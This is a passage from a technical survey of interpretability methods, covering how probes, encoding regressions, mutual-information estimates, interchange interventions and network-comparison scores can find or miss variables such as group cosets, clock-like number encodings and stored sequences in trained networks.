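Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reproduced the set-up but found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the simple case of whether a permutation is even or odd. Instead, they found neurons that sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that send place 1 to place 5.

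Suppose a neuron tests whether the composition sends place $i$ to place $j$, with the second permutation applied first. Say the second permutation sends $i$ to $k$, and the first sends $m$ to $j$. The composition then sends $i$ to $j$ exactly when $k=m$. The neuron can test this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracting the value of $k$ from that of $m$. The result is zero only if the places match. Other neurons test other combinations of $i$ and $j$, and together the neurons identify the composition.

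ReLU sets negative differences to zero, which hides half of this signal, so the network needs more neurons with the signs reversed. If this account is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help. When Stander and colleagues did this in 128 trained networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. The matrix account does not predict this improvement.

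Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both sides had described real properties of the neurons. For five items, the main matrices act on a four-dimensional space, where they permute five evenly spaced vectors just as the permutations reorder the items. A neuron's response to each input is the projection of one of these moved vectors onto a fixed direction. It is therefore a weighted sum of matrix entries, as the first account requires, and constant on cosets, as the second requires. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to one input has this form exactly when it has both properties. Neither account had explained how the neurons combine to produce the right answer.

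To test the explanations, the researchers turned each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. For the coset account, the minimum was zero on all 100 networks. For the new account, it was at least 95% on 45 networks but zero on about half. A minimum of zero doesn't refute an explanation, because the calculation may be too cautious, but in many of the failures the researchers found neurons that departed from the proposed pattern. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not fit, and got similar results. The success of these interventions is therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although their failure could have been strong evidence against it.

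In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later proved that, under an idealized form of training, each neuron in a two-layer network almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (one that cannot be split into smaller ones). This explains the pattern Chughtai and colleagues saw in the weights. It does not by itself show that the network multiplies matrices, because the neurons in Wu and colleagues' combined account have the same property.

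Both groups trained the same architecture on the same task, so the dispute could not have come from a difference between networks. If they had used different architectures, they could easily have published their two descriptions as evidence that different networks learn different algorithms.

### When different inputs lead to different algorithms

Some claimed differences between algorithms seem better supported. Scullen, Kvinge and Jenne (2026), in *Probing the effect of data representation on transformer learning*, trained small transformers on the same permutations written in different notations. Networks trained to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the largest set of items that appear in increasing order, converged on similar internal computations across notations. For other properties, the results varied more and included algorithms specific to one notation.

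The notation could matter. For example, suppose a network must count the pairs of numbers that are in the wrong order in the permutation that turns 12345 into 31254. There are three: 3 and 1, 3 and 2, and 5 and 4. The table shows a way to find the count from each of three notations.

| Notation | Example | A way to count the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The reordered list | 3 1 2 5 4 | Compare all ten pairs |
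| Lehmer code: how many smaller numbers follow each number | 2 0 0 1 0 | Add the five numbers |
| Shortest list of swaps of neighbours | $s_2 s_1 s_4$ | Count the swaps |

A network that adds five numbers and a network that compares ten pairs take different steps, regardless of how each encodes the results. They could still share later steps, such as using the count to decide whether the permutation is even or odd.

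In *PermuFormer*, Kvinge (2026) studied one transformer trained on 306 tasks and six notations. The layer and the point in the model's written answer at which a linear probe could read a property both depended strongly on the task and the notation. For some tasks, the activations for two notations became highly similar. Kvinge suggests that the model keeps details of the notation only when a task needs them. The differences in probe results are weaker evidence for this than the similarities in activations, because a linear probe can succeed at a later layer for one notation even if the model computes the property no later. Scullen and colleagues supplemented their probes by disabling attention heads.

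Differences in architecture can change the steps too. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained recurrent networks and transformers to read a series of tokens and then produce the same number of tokens. The recurrent networks kept a count in their hidden state, and intervening on the part that held it changed how many tokens they produced. Transformers with too few attention layers had to work out the count without a running total.

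A recurrent network passes its state from each token to the next, so it can add one to the total each time. In a transformer, each layer can use only the previous layer's outputs from other positions, so updating a total one position at a time would take about as many layers as there are tokens. A shallow transformer can instead attend to all the earlier tokens at once and compare how many it has read with how many it has produced. If it works this way, replacing its count at one step should affect only that step, because it recomputes the count from the tokens at each step. In a recurrent network, the same replacement should affect every later step. This difference would remain however the networks encoded the count.

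## Probing without fixing the encoding in advance

Nanda found the right probing target for Othello-GPT by tracing single neurons, and Levy and Geva found digit circles by studying the mistakes models make in arithmetic. Such clues are not always available, so researchers also use methods that depend less on guessing the encoding correctly. These methods still make assumptions, and they can miss a variable for different reasons.

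### A bank of probes

The most direct approach is to train a probe for every combination of several targets and several readout families. For an Othello disc, the targets might be its colour and whether it belongs to the player to move, and the readouts might be linear functions, quadratics and small MLPs. The researcher trains the probes on one part of the data, chooses the best on a second and reports its score on a third.

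She needs the third part because the best of many scores is partly luck. If 20 independent probes guess at random on 400 yes-or-no questions, the best will get about 55% right on average. If each probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm among the 20 is 64%. Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels shows how high the best score can get by chance.

A bank can also reveal a poor target. On Othello-GPT, MLP probes for black, white and empty did far better than linear ones. A large gap like this suggests that the activations contain the variable but that another target would better match how they encode it. Smaller gaps may come from training settings. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. With default settings, a two-layer MLP reached 93.9% accuracy and a bilinear probe, which uses products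 of the two words' coordinates, reached 89.0%. After they retuned both probes to reduce memorization, the gap shrank from 4.9 points to 1.8.

The absence of a gap between linear and MLP probes is less informative. For numbers, both kinds of probe were about equally imprecise when given the same logarithmic target, although circular targets later worked well. *Representation in large language models* recommends trying many probes, and cites a proposal to pick the smallest successful ones from families that differ in, for example, the number and size of their hidden layers. This changes the probe's architecture but not its target, so it would not have solved the problem with numbers.

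### Checks on flexible probes

A flexible probe may succeed by learning the task itself. To measure how easily a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang built a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

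The original MLP probe had a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags (from 97.3% to 97.2%). Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not help. A nonlinear probe can therefore be fairly safe if it is small enough.

A variable may be present even when a probe's selectivity is low. Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as a sign that one cannot tell why the probe succeeded. The prompting-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, although the paper's other tests had indicated that the probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Random tags depend on the word's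 identity, which the activations usually encode, so accuracy on these tags reflects the activations too.

A control also has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Position alone could not explain the probes' success, because in the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

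For numerical variables, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares a probe's error with the average error of ten probes trained on shuffled values:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on real values}}{\text{error on shuffled values}}.$$

Comparing a probe's error with its error on shuffled values puts different variables on a common scale but does not correct a poor target. With squared errors and plenty of data, the best a probe can do on shuffled values is guess the average, so the error reduction equals R². A linear probe for the hour as a number would still score 0.63 on the clock hand.

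Another common baseline is an untrained network, but comparing against one can cause a false negative. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model, and a version with untrained layers on top of its word embeddings. An MLP probe for real part-of-speech tags was 97.0% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% accurate on the untrained version. These similar scores probably had different causes. The probe learned random tags much better from the untrained version (95.5% compared with 88.2%), which suggests that it relied more on recognizing words there. Comparing only the scores for real tags could therefore miss part-of-speech information in the trained layer.

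Passing these checks does not show that the network computed the variable. *Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations* studied networks trained on tasks such as combining several cues. Probes could decode Bayesian posteriors (the probabilities an ideal observer would calculate) from the hidden layers. But the networks had not compressed their inputs, even though the task allowed it, and the paper concludes that they were doing something close to re-representing the inputs.

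### Counting the cost of a probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A good probe shortens the message, but the receiver must also have the probe, so a complicated one lengthens it. One way to count the bits adds the cost of the probe's weights. Another, the online code, avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to encode the next block. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at labels number $n_1 < \dots < n_B$, its length is

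$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\ \sum_{j=n_{b-1}+1}^{n_b} \log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(j)},$$

where $q_{b-1}(j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $n_{b-1}$ labels gives to the correct label of example $j$. The message is short if the probe learns quickly.

The table shows their results for ELMo with the first kind of code. Layer 0 contains the word embeddings.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
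|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a word's embedding cannot show whether "walk" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. The description length is still longer for the random tags, since the probe has to memorize them. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings at this layer and found that accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

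"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" reports that the variational and online codes agree, and in most cases they do. One exception is coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For ELMo's second layer, the variational code was 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for an untrained one, while the online code was 55 and 65 kilobits, respectively. A researcher who used only the variational code would have concluded that training had not helped.

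*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents description length as a way to choose between classes of models, so it can be used to compare the members of a bank. In the sign-flip example, a linear probe for colour needs one bit per disc, whereas a quadratic probe needs almost none once the receiver has its coefficients. But sending the coefficients can take many bits. A full quadratic in 64 coordinates has 2,145 of them, and at ten bits each, the quadratic would give a shorter message only after about 21,000 discs. With fewer discs, this crude code would favour the conclusion that colour is absent. Codes that remove unneeded coefficients would do better. Code lengths for different targets are comparable only if the targets contain the same information, as a disc's colour and owner do when the receiver knows whose turn it is.

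### Predicting activations from the variable

*Beyond Decodability* uses an Encoding Probe, a linear regression that predicts the activations from known features of the input, the reverse of the usual direction. The regression first uses all the features, then leaves out one set at a time. A larger rise in the unexplained share of the activations' variance means that the omitted set contributes more beyond the others.

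The paper applied this to BERT and to versions of wav2vec2, a speech model. An ordinary probe on the basic speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures do not show which feature contributes more to the activations. In the reversed regression, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity. The opposite was true in the last four layers of a version trained to recognize speakers. Leaving out the speaker's identity left nearly all the variance unexplained, while leaving out speech sounds made almost no difference. An ordinary probe could still identify the sounds reasonably well.

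Predicting activations from features, instead of features from activations, can solve some encoding problems. With a separate yes-or-no feature for each hour, the regression can learn a different average activation for each one, so it perfectly reconstructs the clock hand or any other encoding that depends only on the hour. The form of the features still matters, because the regression explains only 31% of the variance if it has the hour only as a single number. The paper also found this with speech sounds, where the probabilities of all possible sounds worked better than the single most likely sound.

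The reversed probe also fails on the sign-flip example. The regression explains half of the variance when the disc's colour and whose turn it is are separate features, and all of that comes from the turn. Leaving out colour changes nothing, because black and white discs have the same average activation. The regression succeeds only if it has a feature for each combination of colour and turn.

A small contribution is also weak evidence that a network doesn't encode a feature. The network may encode an important variable along a direction with little variance, and a set of features will seem unimportant if the other sets contain nearly the same information. A set's contribution also depends on its size. When the researchers compressed their 100 numbers describing each word's meaning and form to 25, only about 57% of the set's contribution remained. They therefore trust comparisons of the same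 feature across models more than comparisons of different features.

### Looking at the shape first

Researchers can also look for a pattern in the activations before choosing a probe. They typically vary one quantity, average the activations for each of its values, and plot the averages along their first few principal components. If the points form a circle, researchers can probe for a sine and cosine instead of a single number. Researchers found a disc this way in both kinds of modular-addition network.

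The method works best when the variable accounts for much of the variance. If a yes-or-no variable has a variance of 1 along its own direction and 30 other directions each have a variance of 4, a plot of the first few components will almost certainly miss the variable. Averaging over many inputs with the same value cancels unrelated variation, but it can also erase the signal. In the sign-flip example, averaging by colour gives the same point for black and white, whereas averaging by colour and turn together gives the four corners of a square.

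A circle in a plot of principal components may not show the whole encoding. Suppose a network represents the hour on a clock with twelve units, one per hour, and each hour activates its own unit fully and the two neighbouring units halfway. The similarity between two hours' activations then depends only on how far apart the hours are on the dial, so the principal components are waves around the dial, and the first two trace a perfect circle. But these two components account for only about half of the variance, and no unit's activation is a sine or cosine of the hour.

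Fourier analysis measures how much of the variation in the averages repeats at each frequency as the value increases. It can find a circle that goes around seven times, which would look like a jumble in a plot of activation against value. But if a network encodes the numbers from 0 to 99 along a straight line, the earlier formula for circles gives 61% of the variance at one cycle and 15% at two. A large peak at one cycle is therefore good evidence of a circle only if the other frequencies have almost no variance.

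Topological methods count features such as holes, ignoring bending and stretching. They can detect a loop that twists through many dimensions, which a two-dimensional plot might hide. But they do not show which point on the loop represents which value. They can also fail on noisy data, as when an analysis of modular addition classified circles with small holes as discs.

### Measuring dependence without a readout

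Mutual information does not depend on the encoding, as long as the encoding is reversible. The number, the twelve switches and the clock hand each contain $\log_2 12 \approx 3.58$ bits about the hour. But mutual information is difficult to estimate. If every input has its own activation and a researcher counts how often each activation occurs with each label, every activation occurs once and appears to determine its label, even if the labels are random.

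Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, address this by compressing the activations first. They train one network to replace each block of activations with a code from a set of 64 to 1,024, and another to reconstruct the block from that code. They then estimate mutual information by counting how often pairs of codes occur together. The compressor is trained without labels, so it cannot learn the task as a probe might. In one test, they attached real hidden states to pairs of artificial variables whose mutual information they knew. The estimates ranked the pairs correctly for every number of codes, even when 16 unrelated hidden states shared a label.

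Compression cannot add information, so apart from sampling error the estimate is a lower bound, like a probe's. In one of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' path-finding tasks, the compressor reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes, which can contain at most eight bits. The reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original activations. A compressor trained to reconstruct activations will tend to discard directions with little variance, so it can miss the same variables as a plot of principal components. They therefore rely only on comparisons within the same setting.

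Sampling error pushes the estimate upwards. For $N$ examples and variables with $K_X$ and $K_Y$ possible values, the bias is approximately

$$\frac{(K_X-1)(K_Y-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

Two independent variables with 256 and 64 codes would appear to share about 0.12 bits when estimated from 100,000 examples. The paper's appendix mistakenly gives this bias a minus sign, so its proposed correction would double the error. The main method uses plain counts without this correction.

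Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also object that a probe's error depends on how much its target varies. For example, a probe can predict a constant perfectly even though the activations contain no information about it. This is a good argument against comparing raw errors, but not against measures that correct for the target's uncertainty, such as the lower bound on mutual information that Pimentel and colleagues use.

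### Could the probe have found anything?

With their compressed codes, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that small path-finding models kept information about correct paths they did not output. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for something similar in Gemma-4-31B, an open language model, and at first got a negative result. The prompt described a graph in which actions A and B led to separate branches with different rewards, and the model had to choose one. The probe used the activation just before the answer to pick out the second state on the branch that the model had not chosen. It gave each candidate $c$ the score

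$$z^\top U V^\top e(c),$$

where $z$ is the activation, $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices and $e(c)$ is the embedding of the candidate's label outside the context of the prompt.

The probe had to pick the right one of six candidates for both versions of a graph, so guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time. On 293 pairs that Sion had set aside for a single test, the probe succeeded 2.0% of the time, while a simple baseline that used only features of the text and the model's choice succeeded 19.5% of the time.

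As a positive control, Sion then tested the same type of probe on labels printed in the prompt, such as the first state after the chosen action. The probe could not reliably identify them, so its failure on the other branch meant very little. The activations did contain information, since ordinary linear probes could read the model's choice from them with 97% to 100% accuracy. The control failed because its probe compared the activation with embeddings taken out of context. When Sion instead represented each candidate by its activation inside the prompt, accuracy on the first state after the chosen action rose to about 96%.

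The new probe also identified the unchosen state in up to 82% of individual graphs, but this result was hard to interpret because only two states were possible at that depth. A probe could therefore identify the chosen state and pick the other. A control that did this was right for both versions of a graph 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the probe.

Sion therefore gave the unchosen branch two possible continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and swapped their roles between two versions of each graph. The swapped rules came after both labels in the prompt, so the labels' own activations were identical in the two versions and could not reveal the answer. On the first attempt, accuracy was 47.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the probe identified the first chosen state only 39.9% of the time, well below the 80% Sion had required in advance, so Sion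 treated the result as inconclusive.

With more data and a layer chosen by its performance on the positive control, the probe identified the first chosen state 88.6% of the time and the continuation of the chosen branch 75.6% of the time. It was 52.1% accurate on the unchosen branch (95% interval: 48.0% to 55.7%). This negative result is much more informative than the original one, though the interval still allows a small effect. When the swapped rules came before the labels, accuracy on the unchosen branch was 70.3%. Some information about that branch was therefore readable, and a general claim that the model did not represent it would have been wrong.

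A positive control shows only that the probe can detect the control quantity in the form the network encodes it. If the model encodes the chosen branch one way and the unchosen branch another, a probe could pass every control on the chosen branch and still miss the unchosen one. The best control is as similar as possible to the variable in question, including in signal strength.

### What is a negative result worth?

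*Representation in large language models* argues that one probe's failure is poor evidence that a variable is absent, but that the failure of all attempted probes is strong though defeasible evidence. How strong depends on which probes the researcher attempted. Suppose the variable is as likely to be present as absent, and a bank of probes covers 60% of the plausible encodings, weighted by probability. If the variable is present, the bank detects it 95% of the time when its encoding is covered and never when it is not. If the variable is absent, the bank gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

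When the variable is present, the probability that the bank finds nothing is $1 - 0.6\times0.95 = 0.43$. When it is absent, the probability is 0.95. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{absent}\mid\text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95 + 0.5\times0.43} \approx 0.69.$$

The table gives the same calculation for other levels of coverage. The last column assumes a prior probability of 90% that the variable is present, which may be reasonable if the network performs a task that seems to require it.

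| Plausible encodings covered | Probability of absence, starting from 50% | Probability of absence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.68 |

At 60% coverage, a negative result is only weak evidence of absence. Even if the bank of probes never missed a covered encoding, the probability of absence would rise only from 0.69 to 0.70. Adding a probe with a different target is therefore likely to help more than collecting more data for the existing probes. The different target matters because ten linear probes with the same target may cover no more encodings than one.

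The view in *Representation in large language models* is therefore right only if the attempted probes cover most of the plausible encodings. The paper also says that when all of them fail, the network is probably relying on something like a look-up table. That conclusion would be premature in the 60% case, where there is still a 31% chance that the variable is present. For a network like Othello-GPT, which almost never chose an illegal move, it would be more reasonable to start from a high probability that it tracks the board, and to suspect the probes if they fail.

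The coverage figure is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody can measure it. Researchers who used linear and MLP probes for the logarithm of a number might have estimated their coverage at 90%, since few people were then considering a separate circle for each digit. "Absent" also needs a definition. Nearly every property of the input shares mutual information with the activations, so the question is usually whether the network encodes the variable in a form that its later layers can use. Coverage should then refer to these usable forms.

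### Reporting a negative result

Sion's principle is that a failure to detect something limits what one can say about the instrument and population tested, without establishing absence throughout the model. To let readers judge how much a negative result means, a report should state:

- the layers, positions and inputs that the researchers examined;
- every target and readout family they tried, including those they abandoned, and how many training examples each probe had;
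- the scores of simple baselines, such as a model that sees only the text;
- the positive controls, their scores and how closely they resemble the variable in question;
- the confidence interval, and the smallest effect that the experiment could reliably have detected;
- the plausible encodings that none of the probes could have read.

A suitable conclusion for Sion's final experiment would be that a bilinear probe at layer 40 did not detect which continuation of the unchosen branch led to the reward when the deciding rules came after the labels. It would also include the facts that the same method worked on the chosen branch and that an accuracy up to about six points above chance remains possible.

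## Intervening and comparing networks without a probe

An interchange intervention inserts a state from one run of the network into another and tests how the network's own later layers respond. Because it uses those layers instead of a probe that a researcher designed, it can work even when nobody knows how the network encodes a variable.

### Copying a state between runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network computes $x+y$ at some location $L$ and adds $z$ afterwards. The test has five steps:

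1. Choose two inputs, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). Run the network on the second one and save its activation at $L$.
2. Work out what the algorithm predicts. If $x+y$ comes from the second input and $z$ from the first, the answer should be $(4+5)+3=12$.
3. Run the network on the first input, replace the activation at $L$ with the saved one, and let the later layers finish.
4. Compare the output with 12.
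5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and calculate how often the output matches the prediction.

Without the replacement, the network outputs 6 for the first input and 15 for the second. An output of 12 is therefore good evidence that $x$ and $y$ affect the output through $L$ and that $z$ affects it by another route.

Some swaps produce the predicted output even if $L$ has no effect on it. Two random pairs of digits have the same sum 6.7% of the time, and two random values of an evenly split yes-or-no variable agree half the time. Geiger and colleagues therefore calculate success rates only from pairs where the swap should change the answer.

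They trained BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then applied the method to both. BERT was right on 88.5% of new examples and the LSTM on 46.3%. For each step of a proposed algorithm, they swapped states between all pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. These sets were much smaller for the LSTM than for BERT. However, a set needed only one pair for which the swap should change the answer, so part of the agreement may have come from swaps that made no difference.

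Copying a whole state requires no assumption about the encoding, because the researcher never has to interpret the numbers. Let $F(h,z)$ be the output that the later layers produce from the state $h$ at $L$ and the remaining input $z$. Suppose a second network stores $g(h)$ instead of $h$, where $g$ is any reversible function, and its later layers $\tilde F$ undo $g$. If $h'$ is the state from the other run, then

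$$\tilde F\big(g(h'),z\big) = F(h',z).$$

The swap has the same result in both networks, even if $g$ is so complicated that no practical probe could read the second network. But a linear probe's best score is guaranteed to stay the same only if $g$ is affine.

### A readable quantity with no effect

Geiger and colleagues could use probes to decode the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they tested in BERT, but swaps worked at only a few. A three-neuron network that they built by hand shows how this can happen. Its output is a copy of the second neuron.

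| | First neuron ($x+y$) | Second neuron ($x+y+z$) | Third neuron ($z$) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Run on (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| First run, with the first neuron's value from the second | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

A probe can read $x+y$ perfectly from the first neuron. But after the swap the output is still 6, not 12, because nothing later in the network depends on that neuron.

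### When a state holds several variables

Swapping the whole state does not reveal which variables it contains. Suppose $L$ keeps $x$ and $y$ separately and a later layer adds them. The output after the swap is still 12, although the network has not yet computed $x+y$ at $L$.

The method can also produce a false negative. If $L$ holds both $x+y$ and $z$, copying its state transfers both, and the output is 15. A researcher who expected 12 might conclude that $L$ does not hold $x+y$. This problem is common in transformers because the residual stream at one position can carry many variables.

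To swap $x+y$ alone, the researcher has to specify which part of the state encodes it. Distributed alignment search does this by learning a rotation $R$ of the activation space. For activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the two runs, the new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top\big(m\odot Rh_2 + (1-m)\odot Rh_1\big),$$

where $m$ has a 1 for each rotated coordinate that belongs to the variable and a 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. In other words, the method rotates both states, copies the chosen coordinates and rotates the result back. The network then continues from the new state, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ to bring its output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher finally tests the learned rotation on new pairs of inputs.

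The search again requires alignment maps to be linear. It can find a variable encoded like a clock hand, but only if that variable has its own directions. Sutter and colleagues proved that without the linear restriction, almost any algorithm would appear to fit the network.

Even a linear map can make an ignored variable appear to control the output. In the three-neuron network, the new coordinates could be the first neuron, the second minus the first, and the third. Their values are 3, 3 and 3 in the first run and 9, 6 and 6 in the second. Copying only the first coordinate from the second run into the first gives 9, 3 and 3, which corresponds to neuron values of 9, 12 and 3. The output is now 12, as if the network used its idle neuron. No rotation can do this exactly in this network.

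### A sequence stored by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found the encoding by vector length described earlier, which the linear search misses. They trained gated recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols, each from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. During the repetition, each symbol a network produced became its next input.

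All the network's information about the sequence must pass through its state at the end of reading. Replacing that whole state with the state from another sequence would make the network repeat the other sequence, but would not show how it stores each position. Csordás and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search to look for a separate subspace for each position. When this failed on smaller networks, they searched for subspaces that each held a pair of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the share of output sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over five networks of each size.

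| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal repetition | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear swap, single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear swap, pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit by magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| MLP probe | 2% | 4% | 55% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

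Networks of the two smallest sizes could do the task, yet the linear swaps and both ordinary probes failed almost completely on them. Csordás and colleagues found an explanation in the networks' gates, which control how much of each new input enters the state. In a large network, individual gates closed sharply at different positions, whereas in a small one, all the gates closed gradually together, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

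They also built a simplified model of this encoding. Each symbol has its own vector, and the model adds these vectors together after scaling them by position. The first position has a scale of 1, and each later scale is 0.4 times the one before it. With perpendicular vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1, the sequence "a b" becomes $a+0.4b$, and "b a" becomes $b+0.4a$. The first symbol always has the largest coefficient, because the later scales add up to less than 0.67 even if the same symbol fills all those positions. The network outputs the first symbol, subtracts its vector and can then read the next one.

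No rotation can isolate the second position in this example. Suppose we want to change "a b" to "a a" by copying the second symbol from "b a". The state should change by $0.4a-0.4b$, but the state for "b a" minus the state for "a b" is $-0.6a+0.6b$, which points in the opposite direction. Copying rotated coordinates can only move a state closer to the other run's state or leave it unchanged.

An edit designed for this encoding worked much better. To replace a symbol at position $j$, Csordás and colleagues added the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, multiplied by a scale $s_j$:

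$$h' = h + s_j\odot(E_{\text{new}}-E_{\text{old}}).$$

They learned the vectors and a formula for how the scale $s_j$ changes with position. The edit succeeded 87% of the time on networks with 64 numbers in the state, but only 21% of the time when they held the formula's parameters fixed.

As a positive control, they ran the linear search on networks that received no feedback while repeating the sequence. At size 64, the search for pairs succeeded 95% of the time, so network size alone does not explain the earlier failure. The control is less convincing at size 48, where the search succeeded only 18% of the time and the networks did the task less reliably.

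A nonlinear probe can still give a false negative. The MLP that Csordás and colleagues trained to read this encoding was correct only 4% of the time at size 64, compared with 97% for a probe that removed one symbol at a time. They say that a decoder without feedback cannot read the encoding, but that is too strong as a general statement, because a large enough MLP could carry out all the subtractions itself.

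The edit by magnitude also worked 94% of the time on the largest networks, where the linear search had found a separate subspace for each position. Its success therefore does not show that a network stores positions only by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit could imitate the large networks' gates well enough because those gates also close in order.

At a coarse level, all these networks run the same algorithm. They store the symbol at each position and then output the symbols in order. Linear swaps score 0% on one network and 100% on another, so someone who compared the networks only that way could easily conclude that their algorithms differ. The steps for retrieving a symbol may still differ, since a small network has to remove each symbol before it can read the next.

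### Comparing networks through their variants

All these interventions require someone to propose an algorithm first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. Their method, Congruity, starts by making variants of each network that should still run its original algorithm. For trained language models, they make the variants by altering components that have little effect on the task.

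Each round draws two variants of each network. It then checks whether a variant of the first network is at least as close to the other variant of that network as it is to a variant of the second, and repeats the check with the networks' roles reversed. The distance depends on how well a linear map can predict each variant's activations from the other's. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of rounds in which the two answers are yes, then

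$$\text{Congruity} = 1-|p_1+p_2-1|.$$

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, both shares are about one half and the score is near 1. If every variant is closest to its own kind, both shares are 1 and the score is 0.

The score can also be 1 when the sets are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants are nearly identical and the second network's are scattered widely around them. The first network's variants will always be closer to each other than to the second network's, so $p_1=1$. The second network's variants may all be closer to the first network's than to each other, so $p_2=0$ and the two shares add up to 1.

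Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for the task and compiled each into a transformer. Four programs sort the numbers and then run a check, such as whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates in different ways. For each program, Sun and Toneva trained 100 transformers of various sizes to follow its steps. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

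Networks with the same program had high Congruity. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding programs. The score of 0.43 makes sense because the sorting programs share their first step. However, the training made each network's intermediate steps match those of a compiled program. Networks that learn an algorithm without such guidance may encode its steps in more varied ways, so the calibration doesn't show how often the method would miss a shared algorithm in ordinary networks.

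Sun and Toneva then compared language models from two families, Pythia and GPT-2. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models used one set of components for this and the Pythia models another. Sun and Toneva used ten variants of each model and 200 sentences, and found an average Congruity of 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

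These results agree with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in training data and design. Either difference could reduce the linear similarity of their activations even if they used the same algorithm. A stronger test would include models from different families that use the same algorithm, or models from one family that use different ones. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

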